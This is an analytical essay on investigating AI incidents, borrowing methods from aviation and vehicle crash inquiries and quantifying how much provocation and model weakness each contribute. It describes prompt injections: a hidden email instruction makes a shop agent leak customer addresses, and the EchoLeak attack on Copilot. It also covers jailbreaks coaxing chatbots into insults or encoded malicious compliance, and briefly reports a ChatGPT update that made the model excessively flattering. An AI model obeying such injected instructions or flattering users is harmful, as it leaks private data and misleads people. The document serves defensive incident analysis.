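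This removes a difficulty with jailbreaks in the incident databases, whose coders often have to decide whether a model malfunctioned or somebody misused it. Leveson holds that software rarely "fails" and usually does what its developers built it to do, in a situation where that behaviour is unsafe. A chatbot that follows a customer's instructions is working as built, so an analyst using STAMP would ask what should have prevented those instructions from leading to an insult.

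Leveson distinguishes three levels of cause. The lowest level consists of the events, such as the insult. The second consists of the conditions that produced them, which here include the man's coaxing, the model's weakness and the shared conversation. The top level consists of the reasons those conditions could exist. Perhaps nobody at the shop had the job of considering what visitors might do, and complaints went to an inbox that no one read. Leveson argues that fixing top-level causes does the most good, because the same ones contribute to many different losses. For example, an unread inbox could also keep the shop from learning that its chatbot quotes the wrong prices.

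CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) is the investigation method that goes with STAMP. For each person, organisation or machine with a part in controlling the hazard, the analyst records its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the flaws in its process model and the context in which it acted. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* work through Paul Nelson's analysis of Comair flight 5191. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but its crew tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, and that runway was too short.

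An investigator could have stopped at the pilots, who didn't check their compass heading against the runway's and had chatted for 40 seconds when the rules required silence. Nelson, himself a Comair pilot, kept going:

- The pilots believed that they were on the right runway. Construction had changed the route to it, and their chart was out of date.
- The airport had faxed a notice of the change to Comair, but the airline didn't pass it on with the flight's papers. It trusted the airport's recorded broadcast to cover such notices.
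- The controller left the notice out of the broadcast and cleared the aircraft for take-off while it was waiting at the wrong runway. He was tired and was doing two jobs.
- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted two controllers on duty, but had said so only verbally and had not checked.

Each entry identifies something different for someone to fix, and none depends on deciding who was most at fault. The slides say that blame "is for the courts" and gets in the way of understanding. To counter hindsight bias, they advise analysts to assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, and to ask why each action made sense at the time.

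This is good advice for analyzing the actions of staff at a shop or a software company, but the assumption is false for an attacker. His action made sense to him because he wanted to steal something, and the shop learns little from that about what to repair. CAST therefore works best for analyzing the actions of people who did not set out to cause the harm.

### A prompt injection in STPA-Sec

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is Leveson's method for finding hazards before an accident. In 2013 William Young and Leveson adapted it to security as STPA-Sec, which starts with the losses an organisation can't accept and works back to the conditions that allow them. Attackers are considered late in the analysis, as one of several things that could cause a constraint to fail.

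Suppose the furniture shop also has an AI agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and sends replies. A stranger emails a question about sofas and hides an instruction in it for the agent to send him the home addresses of last week's customers. The agent sends them.

An analyst using STPA-Sec would begin with the loss, in this case customers' addresses reaching an outsider. She would then describe the vulnerable state that makes the loss possible, in which the agent can read every address and write to anyone while handling text from strangers. From this she would derive the constraint that the agent may send a customer's details only to that customer or to the shop's staff.

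She waits until then to ask how the constraint could break. A hostile email could break it, but so could an honest one, for instance if a customer mentioned a neighbour's order and the agent replied with the neighbour's address. The same check on outgoing messages could stop both leaks, and the shop could install it without knowing who might attack or why.

After the theft, the analyst could use the headings from CAST to record what each party got wrong:

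| | The agent | The shop | The software company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | To protect customers' details | To limit what the agent can read and send | To warn shops of known weaknesses and provide safeguards |
| Unsafe action | Sent the addresses | Gave the agent every address and let it write to anyone | Supplied no check on outgoing messages |
| Flaw in its picture of the situation | Treated a stranger's text as an instruction from the shop | Assumed that the software would recognise an attack | Assumed that shops would restrict the agent's access |
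| Context | Instructions and emails reached it as one stream of text | Few staff and many emails to answer | Customers had complained about approval requests |

The table has no column for the stranger. There would be little to put in one, because nobody had made him responsible for protecting the addresses and he understood the situation accurately. The table is a good list of repairs, but it leaves out his part in the theft.

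According to *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, STPA-Sec also doesn't consider issues that are critical to security but not to safety, such as data confidentiality. The paper's proposed adaptation follows the flow of data instead. An analyst who thinks of losses mainly as injuries, damage or interrupted service might never list a leaked address, and the rest of her analysis would then miss it. She also needs to know what attackers want and can do, because the original STPA gives little guidance about deliberate causes.

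### A framework for AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this tradition to AI agents by dividing the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same across uses, such as its training data, training methods, standing instructions (the system prompt) and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools). Contextual factors are specific to one use, and include the task, the tools and the information the agent reads, such as a prompt injection. Cognitive errors are observable breakdowns in what the agent does. It may miss something, misunderstand it, make a bad decision or carry out a sound decision badly.

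Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm, and the other two groups help explain them. Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive errors" to suggest hypotheses and find patterns, not to imply a human-like mental state. For example, some models have complied with malicious requests encoded as strings of letters and digits, although they would have refused the same requests in plain English. This looks like a failure of understanding, so a developer might check whether the model makes similar errors in less common languages.

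The framework connects each group of causes to the evidence that could confirm it:

| Evidence | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documents and records of changes | Yes | No | No |
| User's prompts, outside material such as emails and web pages, details of the tools | No | Yes | No |
| Model's written reasoning, responses and actions, with times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

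Public databases seldom have any of this evidence. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. They can tell from public information that the scaffolding didn't filter out the hidden instructions or stop the leak (system factors), and that an attacker could place a malicious request in an inbox that Copilot read (a contextual factor). But they can't tell what the cognitive error was. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

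The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. Labelling outside text more clearly might help in the first case but do little in the second, where the developer would need to change which instructions the model obeys. The model's written reasoning might show which explanation was correct, although Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

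Logs may also be missing by the time someone investigates. When Ezell and colleagues were writing, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage by default. An investigator who heard about an ordinary failure after two months might find no log, while the log of a detected jailbreak could still exist. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when agents do riskier work such as making purchases. They acknowledge that this would conflict with some privacy policies and that, without regulation, it depends on companies cooperating.

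### Attackers as context

Ezell and colleagues put a malicious email in the same broad group as a page behind a paywall or an outdated software library. This is reasonable for someone repairing an agent, because the developer controls the scaffolding and the deployer controls which inboxes the agent reads, but neither controls what strangers do.

However, unlike other parts of the context, such as an outdated library, an attacker responds to repairs. If his email gets blocked, he can write another. A repair that removes the agent's access to private addresses will probably last longer than one that blocks a particular phrase. To judge how long a repair will last, an investigator needs to know what the attacker wanted and how hard he tried, but the framework has no heading for either.

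Tracing causes past the last person to act doesn't rule out holding the attacker responsible. Ezell and colleagues aim to explain incidents so that people can prevent more of them, and the sender of an email can be guilty of a crime even when the email is analysed as part of an agent's context. Some of the evidence they want kept, such as times and anonymised user identifiers, could also help identify a user who jailbreaks an agent. It would help less with a prompt injection, where the identifiers belong to the victim. An investigator could fill that gap by adding a separate entry for the provoker, as in VERIS.

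### Whether systems analysis lets culprits disappear

Critics can object that this approach excuses everyone. If an analyst explains each act by its context, the fraudster's email becomes one more condition, alongside the missing filter and the overworked staff. The shop's customers may find this offensive, since someone stole their addresses on purpose. The approach can also fail to prevent further thefts, because if the shop repairs its agent and nobody pursues the thief, he can send the same email to another shop.

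Safety specialists have taken this objection seriously in their own field. In a foreword to GAIN Working Group E's guide, Reason says that the "no-blame" cultures of the 1990s improved on punishing people for honest mistakes but had two serious weaknesses. They didn't confront people who wilfully and often repeatedly did dangerous things, and they had no proper way to tell blameworthy acts from blameless ones. Dekker, in *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, sets out further arguments for making this distinction, including that the public needs protection from intentional misbehaviour.

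Their reply is a just culture, in which people can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment but know which acts will still be punished. The definition on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, protects actions that fit a person's training and experience, but not gross negligence or "wilful violations and destructive acts". Reason recommends separating the department that collects safety reports from the one that disciplines people. Investigators can then study how an accident happened while someone else decides whether anyone deserves punishment.

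America's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, shows how this works. Under the rules Reason quotes, the FAA would not fine a pilot or suspend his licence for a violation if it was "inadvertent and not deliberate", he reported it within ten days, he had a clean record for the previous five years and he met certain other conditions. The protection didn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA's staff screened out reports of criminal behaviour before adding the rest to their database. Reports rose from about 400 a month at the start to more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s.

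The increase suggests that pilots trusted the system, but more reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Reports at British Airways more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while those in the two most serious risk categories fell by two-thirds in the last two of those years, though the airline may have made other improvements in that time. Reason also describes a Swedish study in which a new reporting scheme brought more suggestions from workers but no significant fall in accidents. In a follow-up study that trained workers to recognise critical incidents, injuries became 56% less severe but accidents were no less frequent.

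If applied to AI unchanged, these rules would not protect a researcher who jailbreaks a model to find its weaknesses, because they cover only inadvertent acts and she acts deliberately. Yet her report may be the most useful one the developer receives. A just culture for AI would have to protect deliberate testing in good faith while still excluding fraud, and it would need a way to tell them apart.

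The reply from just culture also depends on there being a separate process for blame. An airline has a disciplinary procedure, backed by a regulator and the courts. But nobody is likely to prosecute a man for making a shop's chatbot rude, and the shop may not know his name. If the safety investigator leaves him out because blame is someone else's job, he may not appear in any record. She can avoid this by describing his actions without assigning blame.

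## How accident investigators treat deliberate acts

Air accident investigators have long described deliberate acts without assigning blame. When a pilot crashes an airliner on purpose, they can say so and then ask why nobody stopped the pilot, but they don't decide who deserves punishment.

### Prevention without blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, sets the basic rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to its founding convention. Paragraph 3.1, which SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) reproduces, makes prevention the sole objective and adds that it is "not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability".

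In the United States, Congress requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to determine the "probable cause" of the accidents it investigates, and the board often adds contributing factors. For the Comair crash in Kentucky, it gave the probable cause as the pilots' failure to use the available cues to check which runway they were on. It listed their off-topic conversation and a gap in the FAA's rules on crossing runways as contributing factors. Unlike Nelson's analysis of the same crash, this ranks the causes and puts the pilots first. The format somewhat resembles the MIT taxonomy's single "main cause", but it allows for other causes.

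The NTSB determines an accident's probable cause, not legal guilt or liability. Its report *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) notes at the start that US law keeps the board's reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. An investigation's main product is its safety recommendations, which the board can't enforce. In April 2000, for example, the board asked the FAA to require video recorders in airliner cockpits. Two years later, the board still classed the FAA's response as unacceptable.

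European recommendations aren't binding either, but the organisations that receive them must report what action they have taken or are considering. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (BEA, 2016), the French air accident bureau's report, explains that under EU law a recommendation never creates a presumption of fault. This makes it easier for investigators to recommend changes at an airline without implying that it caused the crash.

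### When investigators suspect a crime

If investigators suspect what aviation law calls "unlawful interference", such as a hijacking or sabotage, Annex 13 requires them to make sure the aviation security authorities are told immediately. In the EU, investigators must pass the relevant evidence to the judicial authorities at once, but they may decide to continue the safety investigation.

Under US law, the National Transportation Safety Board must give the FBI priority in an investigation if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, finds that circumstances reasonably indicate an intentional criminal act. The board can still continue its own inquiry.

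Separate criminal and safety inquiries are useful because they have different purposes. A prosecutor usually has to prove what the suspect intended, and may have nobody to charge if the suspect died in the crash. A safety investigator needs to understand what happened well enough to recommend a repair, which is sometimes possible without knowing why anyone did it.

### EgyptAir 990: the act without the motive

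On 31 October 1999, EgyptAir flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from New York to Cairo, killing all 217 people on board. The Boeing 767 came down in international waters, so the investigation belonged to Egypt, the country of registry. Egypt asked the NTSB to take over. Early on, the NTSB said publicly that it was considering handing the case to the FBI, but it kept the lead and the FBI assisted.

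The captain had gone to the toilet, leaving the relief first officer alone in the cockpit. About a minute and a half later, the autopilot disconnected, the throttles moved to idle and the aircraft dived. NTSB investigators concluded that the first officer had done all this, mainly from the two flight recorders:

- The autopilot sounds a warning when it disconnects, unless a pilot has switched it off by hand. The cockpit recorder picked up no warning.
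- The throttles moved back more than twice as fast as the automatic system could move them. They also moved a second before the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, pushed the nose down. The first officer therefore wasn't reacting to a dive.
- After the captain returned, the left elevator moved to raise the nose and the right one to lower it. Tests showed that two pilots working against each other could produce this split.
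- Someone cut off the fuel to both engines during the dive. The captain asked in surprise whether the first officer had done it, and then repeatedly told him, "Pull with me."

The investigators also examined four possible elevator failures in depth. None would have produced the movements the flight data recorder captured, and the pilots could have recovered from any of them.

The board found that the probable cause was the relief first officer's control inputs, which made the aircraft depart from normal flight and crash. It said it had not determined the reason for his actions, and its finding does not use the words "deliberate" or "suicide".

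One piece of evidence shows why this caution was sensible. The first officer quietly repeated an Arabic phrase eleven times, before and during the dive. It was first translated as "I place my fate in the hands of God", which sounds like a farewell. Investigators later changed the translation to "I rely on God", and Egyptian officials explained that people often say this when starting an everyday task. The phrase is poor evidence of a wish to die. Investigators used it mainly as evidence that he wasn't surprised. That inference depends much less on the translation, because it rests on how calmly he kept repeating the phrase as the aircraft dived and on the fact that he never called for help.

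#### Egypt's objections

The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority (ECAA) rejected the finding in a response that the NTSB attached to its report. The ECAA argued that there was no evidence of intent or motive, and that the FBI had investigated the first officer's background and found no sign of a criminal act. It also pointed to sheared or deformed rivets in the elevator controls, both in the wreckage and on other 767s. Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, quotes the Egyptian team's view that a double failure of the elevator's power units "must be considered as a plausible cause", although the team could not confirm it.

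Egypt's case relies partly on the idea that nobody should attribute such an act to a pilot without showing a motive. The lack of a known motive is evidence against a deliberate act, because few pilots would crash an airliner for no reason. But the recorders provide direct evidence of what he did, and the failure Egypt proposed would not explain why someone cut off the fuel. The evidence for the board's finding about the act is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any claim about his motive would have been.

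The Egyptian team had a stronger case when it complained that suspicion of the first officer had narrowed the search for other hazards. By its account, it had to press the NTSB to examine the rivets and eventually wrote to the FAA in June 2000. Boeing then found that a routine check, due every 400 hours, could miss a sheared part in the elevator controls. The FAA ordered inspections that August and stricter ones the following March. The rivets probably didn't cause the crash, but they were worth repairing, and investigators would have missed them if they had considered only the first officer's actions.

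An incident database could copy the board's distinction. On the MIT form, the crash's main cause would be "Human" and its intent would be "Other", and choosing "Other" for intent would not cast doubt on "Human" as the cause.

### Germanwings 9525: past the culprit

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then set the autopilot to descend and kept the door locked. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people on board.

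The French bureau, the BEA, received the cockpit recorder the next day. The recording led investigators to suspect unlawful interference, so they had to share their evidence with the judicial authorities. They chose to continue the safety investigation. In an early statement on its page *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, the BEA said it would look for "systemic weaknesses", including in the logic of the door lock and in how airlines detect psychological problems.

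This time the evidence supported a finding about intent. On the previous flight, while alone in the cockpit, the co-pilot had several times selected an altitude of 100 feet, the same setting he later used in the crash. On the crash flight, he ignored calls from air traffic controllers and knocking on the cockpit door. In its final report, the BEA attributed the crash to his "deliberate and planned action" and his decision to commit suicide. It also named a second cause, the failure of the medical certification system to keep a seriously ill pilot from flying.

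#### Why nobody had stopped him

The investigators found that neither the airline nor the authorities could have kept the co-pilot from flying that day, because nobody had told them he was ill. They went on to ask why nobody had reported his illness, rather than treating the finding as an excuse for everyone else.

The system relied on pilots to report their own illnesses. The co-pilot's illness had probably impaired his judgement, and he also had reasons to keep quiet. If he lost his licence, his insurance would pay him a single sum of about €60,000, roughly what his training had cost, and nothing would replace his salary. He would also lose the career he had wanted.

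His doctors knew that he was ill, and one had diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash. But German doctors who broke medical confidentiality could face up to a year in prison. The law made an exception for "imminent danger" but didn't define the term. The doctors gave him sick notes and probably assumed he would stay at home, but he didn't always pass the notes on to the airline.

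Having a second pilot also didn't protect against a deliberate act. Aviation authorities accept up to a 1% risk a year that a pilot will become incapacitated, because they assume the other pilot can take over. This works for a heart attack, which is unlikely to happen just when the other pilot is out of the cockpit. But a pilot who means to crash can choose a moment when he is alone, so one pilot's failure and the other's absence are not independent. The BEA suggested a target at least 100 times stricter for disorders that could lead to such an act, but acknowledged that it might be hard to reach.

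According to the summary version of BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone*, the bureau made eleven recommendations. They went to European and international bodies, including the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the airlines' trade association, IATA:

| Weakness | Recommendations | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors lacked clear rules on when to warn the authorities | 4 | World Health Organization, European Commission, German transport ministry, German Medical Association |
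| Pilots who reported an illness could lose their income | 2 | EASA, IATA |
| Authorities had too little data on pilots who became incapacitated in flight | 2 | EASA and EU member states |
| Pilots with a history of mental illness had no set plan for follow-up | 1 | EASA |
| Many countries had no clear way for pilots on antidepressants to keep flying | 1 | EASA |
| Pilots needed more support from their peers | 1 | EASA |

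Making these changes doesn't excuse the co-pilot or require knowing exactly what he was thinking. The BEA was also careful not to overstate the evidence, writing only that the unclear rules, his finances and his fear for his licence "may have contributed".

#### The cockpit door

The locked cockpit door passes the but-for test, since the captain could probably have got back in if it had been weaker. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators had required doors that could withstand gunfire and forced entry, assuming that the danger would come from the passenger cabin.

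The BEA considered fingerprint locks, a key that a pilot could take when leaving the cockpit, and moving the cockpit door so that the toilet would be inside the secure area. It recommended none of them because each would reduce security or cost money for little or no security benefit, and because it judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater threat. It saw some benefit in requiring two people in the cockpit at all times, but warned that this would let another person into the cockpit and could not rule out a suicide.

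Investigators who look beyond the culprit may find contributing factors that it is reasonable to leave unchanged. For example, a chatbot's developer might find that a safeguard against one kind of abuse had made another kind easier, and reasonably decide to keep it. The record should still mention the safeguard, so that others can reconsider that decision if the threats change.

### A finding for the furniture shop

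Suppose investigators applied both practices to the chatbot that insulted a customer. They might write:

> A visitor spent an hour coaxing the chatbot into rude replies, and it then insulted another customer. The investigators did not determine whether the visitor wanted that to happen. The shop relied on the model to stay polite while strangers shared a conversation with it. Limited guidance from the software company and an unread complaints inbox may have contributed.

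The report describes the man's actions and leaves his motive open. It also covers the shop and the software company, which would receive the recommendations because the man cannot redesign the service.

Such a finding takes more space than a code like "Human, Other", and a researcher could not easily count a thousand findings written as paragraphs. But a database could store the act, the motive, the failed safeguard and the contributing factors in separate fields, and link the recommendations to the organisations that must respond to them.

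### Tesla Autopilot: misuse as a design finding

Deliberate crashes are rare, so investigators study them one at a time. When many people misuse a product in similar ways, investigators can look for a pattern instead. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) did this in an inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024.

Autopilot kept a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver had to keep watching the road. After a crash in which the driver hadn't been watching, NHTSA asked whether Autopilot's design had encouraged the inattention.

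According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), its staff reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot wasn't in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
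- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the driver inadvertently switched off the automatic steering and the car left the road.

The staff also tested vehicles and compared Tesla's system with those of other manufacturers. They concluded that Autopilot was easy to switch on and did enough of the driving to encourage drivers to trust it, but had weak checks on their attention. This mismatch "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Foreseeable misuse, which is also a term in product law, apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

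NHTSA didn't have to know each driver's reasons, because the repeated pattern across models and hardware versions was evidence about the design. The summary supports the conclusion that better controls could have prevented some of these crashes. It doesn't show that Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving, because it gives no crash rate per mile.

Tesla had already recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023 to improve the warnings and controls. Tesla said it agreed to the recall to settle the matter and did not accept the agency's analysis, according to the company's account in AutoInformed.

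#### What followed

On the day NHTSA closed the inquiry, it opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that had received the remedy. It also notes that owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Twenty crashes among two million vehicles don't prove that the recall failed, but a safeguard against inattention is weaker if inattentive drivers can switch it off.

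By January 2026, Tesla had applied the software remedy to 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure how many drivers now watch the road. In March 2026, NHTSA moved a separate inquiry into Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system to the stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

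A recent crash shows the safety and criminal processes running side by side. According to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026), NHTSA began investigating in June after a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver had told sheriff's deputies that he was using driver assistance. The authorities charged him with manslaughter the following month, according to Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). The regulator can still find fault with the design, whether or not the court convicts him.

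The Autopilot reasoning applies only partly to jailbreaks. If thousands of customers get shop chatbots to swear, that is good evidence of a design weakness, just as hundreds of similar crashes were. But inattentive drivers don't want to crash, while a provoker wants the failure or something close to it, so a better warning that might make a distracted driver look up won't stop a determined jailbreaker.

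### Evidence and powers

The investigators reached these findings because they could obtain evidence that nobody would have published voluntarily. The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses, and NHTSA can require a manufacturer to answer questions. Editors of the AI Incident Database have no such powers.

| Inquiry | Main evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| EgyptAir 990 | Two flight recorders, wreckage, radar, simulator and ground tests | The first officer's reason, any video of the cockpit, some elevator parts |
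| Germanwings 9525 | Two flight recorders, medical history, toxicology | Interviews with the co-pilot's doctors |
| Autopilot | Tesla's crash reports and answers, complaints, vehicle tests | Enough data to assess some of the 956 crashes |
| A typical AI incident record | Press reports and other public documents | Usually the full conversation, the system's settings and the developer's tests |

Even investigators with official powers cannot always get the evidence they want. Fortune (2016) reported that none of the doctors who had treated the Germanwings co-pilot agreed to speak to the French or German investigators. In the EgyptAir case, the Egyptian team complained that 8 of its 18 requests for radar data had been refused on the grounds that the material was classified. It also objected that Boeing would not run wind-tunnel tests at the speeds the aircraft had reached. Investigators often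 need the manufacturer's help to understand the machine, even when the manufacturer has an interest in the findings.

The public may also see less than the investigators do. The NTSB published an English transcript of the EgyptAir cockpit recording, so readers could check its reasoning and Egypt could dispute it. Records of Tesla crashes are less open. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that driver assistance was on in a fatal crash, according to Tesla's data, but the details were redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports the same problem in three more cases that November. A record that the system was "engaged" doesn't establish that it caused the crash or that the driver was misusing it.

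For AI incidents, outsiders depend mainly on what companies choose to disclose, which is usually little. Richards and colleagues found a formal response from a developer, deployer or other party in only 48 (5%) of the 962 incidents they studied. They contrast this with another researcher's study of the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. The researcher could identify 24 sources of risk because official transport investigators had already published detailed reports. No such reports exist for most incidents in the database.

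Better access to records would not settle every case. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its ChatGPT models excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which had all the records. The company's best explanation was that several changes had combined to do harm, though each had looked beneficial alone. An outside investigator with the same logs might have done no better, but someone relying on press reports would have had little chance of finding that explanation.

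The EU took a step towards formal investigation in 2025, when the third draft of its code of practice for general-purpose AI called for reports that describe the chain of events behind an incident and analyse its root causes. When Ezell and colleagues were writing, the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what evidence to use.

Such a duty also differs from creating an accident board, because the company analyzes its own failure. It has the best evidence and the engineers who understand it, but if a jailbreaker was involved, it could easily end the analysis at the jailbreaker's actions.

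## Measuring how much the provocation and the model each contributed

An investigator with the chat log and access to the model can rerun a chatbot's conversation without the provocation, or with a different model, and count how often the failure recurs. She can then apply the but-for test by measurement rather than by imagining what would have happened, as investigators must when an accident, such as a plane crash, can't be repeated.

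### Replaying the event

The usual alternative is for a person or a language model to read the transcript and name the step that went wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) objects that reading a transcript alone can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that happened alongside it. Language models have also done badly as judges, with a best accuracy of about 14% at picking the decisive step on one benchmark of failed agent runs, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026). *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that, on some other test sets, a judge could be right 67% to 96% of the time by always naming the last step, so a high score there may only reflect that habit.

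Shah's software reruns an agent's task from a chosen step after making one change. It can sample the same model's decision again, force a different action, alter what a tool returned, edit the history or swap the model. The last two changes suit provoked failures, because editing the history can remove the provocation and swapping the model tests whether another model has the same weakness.

In the furniture shop case, the investigator would also need to replay the conversation unaltered. A chatbot's replies vary by chance, so if she removed the man's messages and got a polite answer, the answer might have been polite even with his messages left in. Canale and Soulis use this control, which they call a placebo. They restore an agent to the moment before a mistake, run a replacement action five times and the original action five times, and subtract the original's success rate from the replacement's.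 Their benchmark includes only failures that recur in at least 80% of unaltered replays, so it would exclude a jailbreak that works 40% of the time, although most developers would consider that a serious weakness.

Deleting only the man's messages would not remove all the effects of the provocation, because after an hour of coaxing the log also contains the chatbot's own rude replies. The chatbot would then read a transcript in which it had been rude for no apparent reason. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish the direct effect of that history, measured by editing what the model sees at one moment, from the total effect of an event, measured by restarting before it happened. To find the total effect of the coaxing, the investigator would restart before the man's first message and let the chatbot write all its replies afresh.

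The narrower edit is better for finding which message made the chatbot turn rude. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which describes a system for managing what agents read, uses this kind of edit because a full rerun takes a lot of resources and may turn out differently for unrelated reasons.

An investigator can also keep the wording the same and change its apparent source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took false claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. For the email used to steal customers' addresses, an investigator could attribute the hidden instruction to the shop in some replays and to a stranger in others. If the agent obeyed equally often in both, it was probably ignoring the source.

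The investigator can swap the model fairly by giving several provokers an hour with each model, as in the substitution test. This produces failure rates across many conversations rather than a verdict on one.

### The probability of necessity

Suppose her tests show how often each model insults a customer:

| | Ordinary conversations | Provoked conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's model | 0.2% | 40% |
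| A reference model | 0.1% | 5% |

The probability of necessity is the probability that a failure would not have happened without a particular cause, given that both the cause and the failure did happen. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that under two assumptions it equals the excess risk divided by the risk:

- For the provocation, it is (40 − 0.2) / 40 = 0.995. In 1,000 provoked conversations, the shop's model fails 400 times, and about 2 of those failures would have happened anyway.
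- For the model, it is (40 − 5) / 40 = 0.875. With the reference model, 50 of the 400 failures would still have happened.

The two figures add up to 1.87 because most of these failures needed both causes, and each calculation counts those failures in full. The figures are therefore not shares of responsibility, and 99.5% for the provocation does not mean that only 0.5% is left for the model.

One of the two assumptions is that there is no confounding, meaning that provoked and ordinary conversations don't differ in any other way that affects the failure rate. This assumption could easily fail in data from real use. For example, provokers may seek out chatbots with a reputation for being easy to break, which would make provocation look more powerful than it is. In a test, the investigator can avoid the problem by choosing at random which conversations to provoke.

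The other assumption is that the cause never prevents a failure. Provocation might prevent one if a clumsy attack set off a filter that ended a conversation in which the chatbot would have insulted someone unprompted. The formula then gives only the lowest possible value. This hardly matters for the provocation, since the true value must lie between 0.995 and 1.

It matters more for the model, because different models often fail in different conversations. The reference model might insult customers in some conversations where the shop's model stays polite. The model's probability of necessity could therefore be anywhere from 0.875 to 1. If the reference model failed in 30% of provoked conversations, the range would be 0.25 to 1, which is too wide to be very useful.

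According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often treated a doubling of risk as enough for legal responsibility. Without confounding, a factor that more than doubles the risk has a probability of necessity above one half. Here the provocation multiplies the risk by 200 and the model multiplies it by 8, so both pass the test and it doesn't distinguish between them.

### Splitting the excess risk

To get shares that add up, the investigator can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. She starts from the reference model in ordinary conversations, with a failure rate of 0.1%, and ends with the shop's model in provoked ones, at 40%. The 39.9 percentage points between them are the excess to divide. She adds the two causes in each possible order and averages what each one contributes:

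| Order | Added by the provocation | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Provocation first | 4.9 points (from 0.1% to 5%) | 35 points (from 5% to 40%) |
| Model first | 39.8 points (from 0.2% to 40%) | 0.1 points (from 0.1% to 0.2%) |
| Average | 22.35 points | 17.55 points |

The provocation gets 56% of the excess and the model 44%.

These figures are less precise than they look. The provocation alone adds 4.9 points, and the model alone adds 0.1. The other 34.9 points appear only when both are present. The Shapley value splits those points equally between the two causes by a convention about fairness, and no experiment could show that an equal split is correct.

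Each cause's share also depends on how many causes are listed. If a failure occurs only when three conditions are all present, the method gives each a third. An investigator who counted the man's coaxing as two causes, such as a role-playing request and his persistence, could reduce the model's share without learning anything new about the model.

Shah applies the same method to individual steps of an agent's run. Shah tested it on an artificial case in which the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and about zero to an irrelevant one. The total was 0.909, against a true value of 0.91. This shows that the software can recover an equal split built into a test case, but Shah validated it only on artificial cases.

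The split also depends on what the investigator compares the event with:

| Standard of comparison | Provocation's share | Model's share |
|---|---|---|
| The original figures | 56% | 44% |
| A reference model that fails in 30% of provoked conversations | 87% | 13% |
| A help page that can't insult anyone | 50% | 50% |
| Conversations with angry customers instead of ordinary ones, with failure rates of 10% for the shop's model and 1% for the reference model | 44% | 56% |

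The shop's chatbot behaves identically in all four rows. Its share falls to about 13% in the second row only because the reference model is worse. The last row instead changes the standard for the man's behavior. If the shop should expect angry customers, only what he did beyond being angry counts as provocation, and most of the excess is then attributed to the model.

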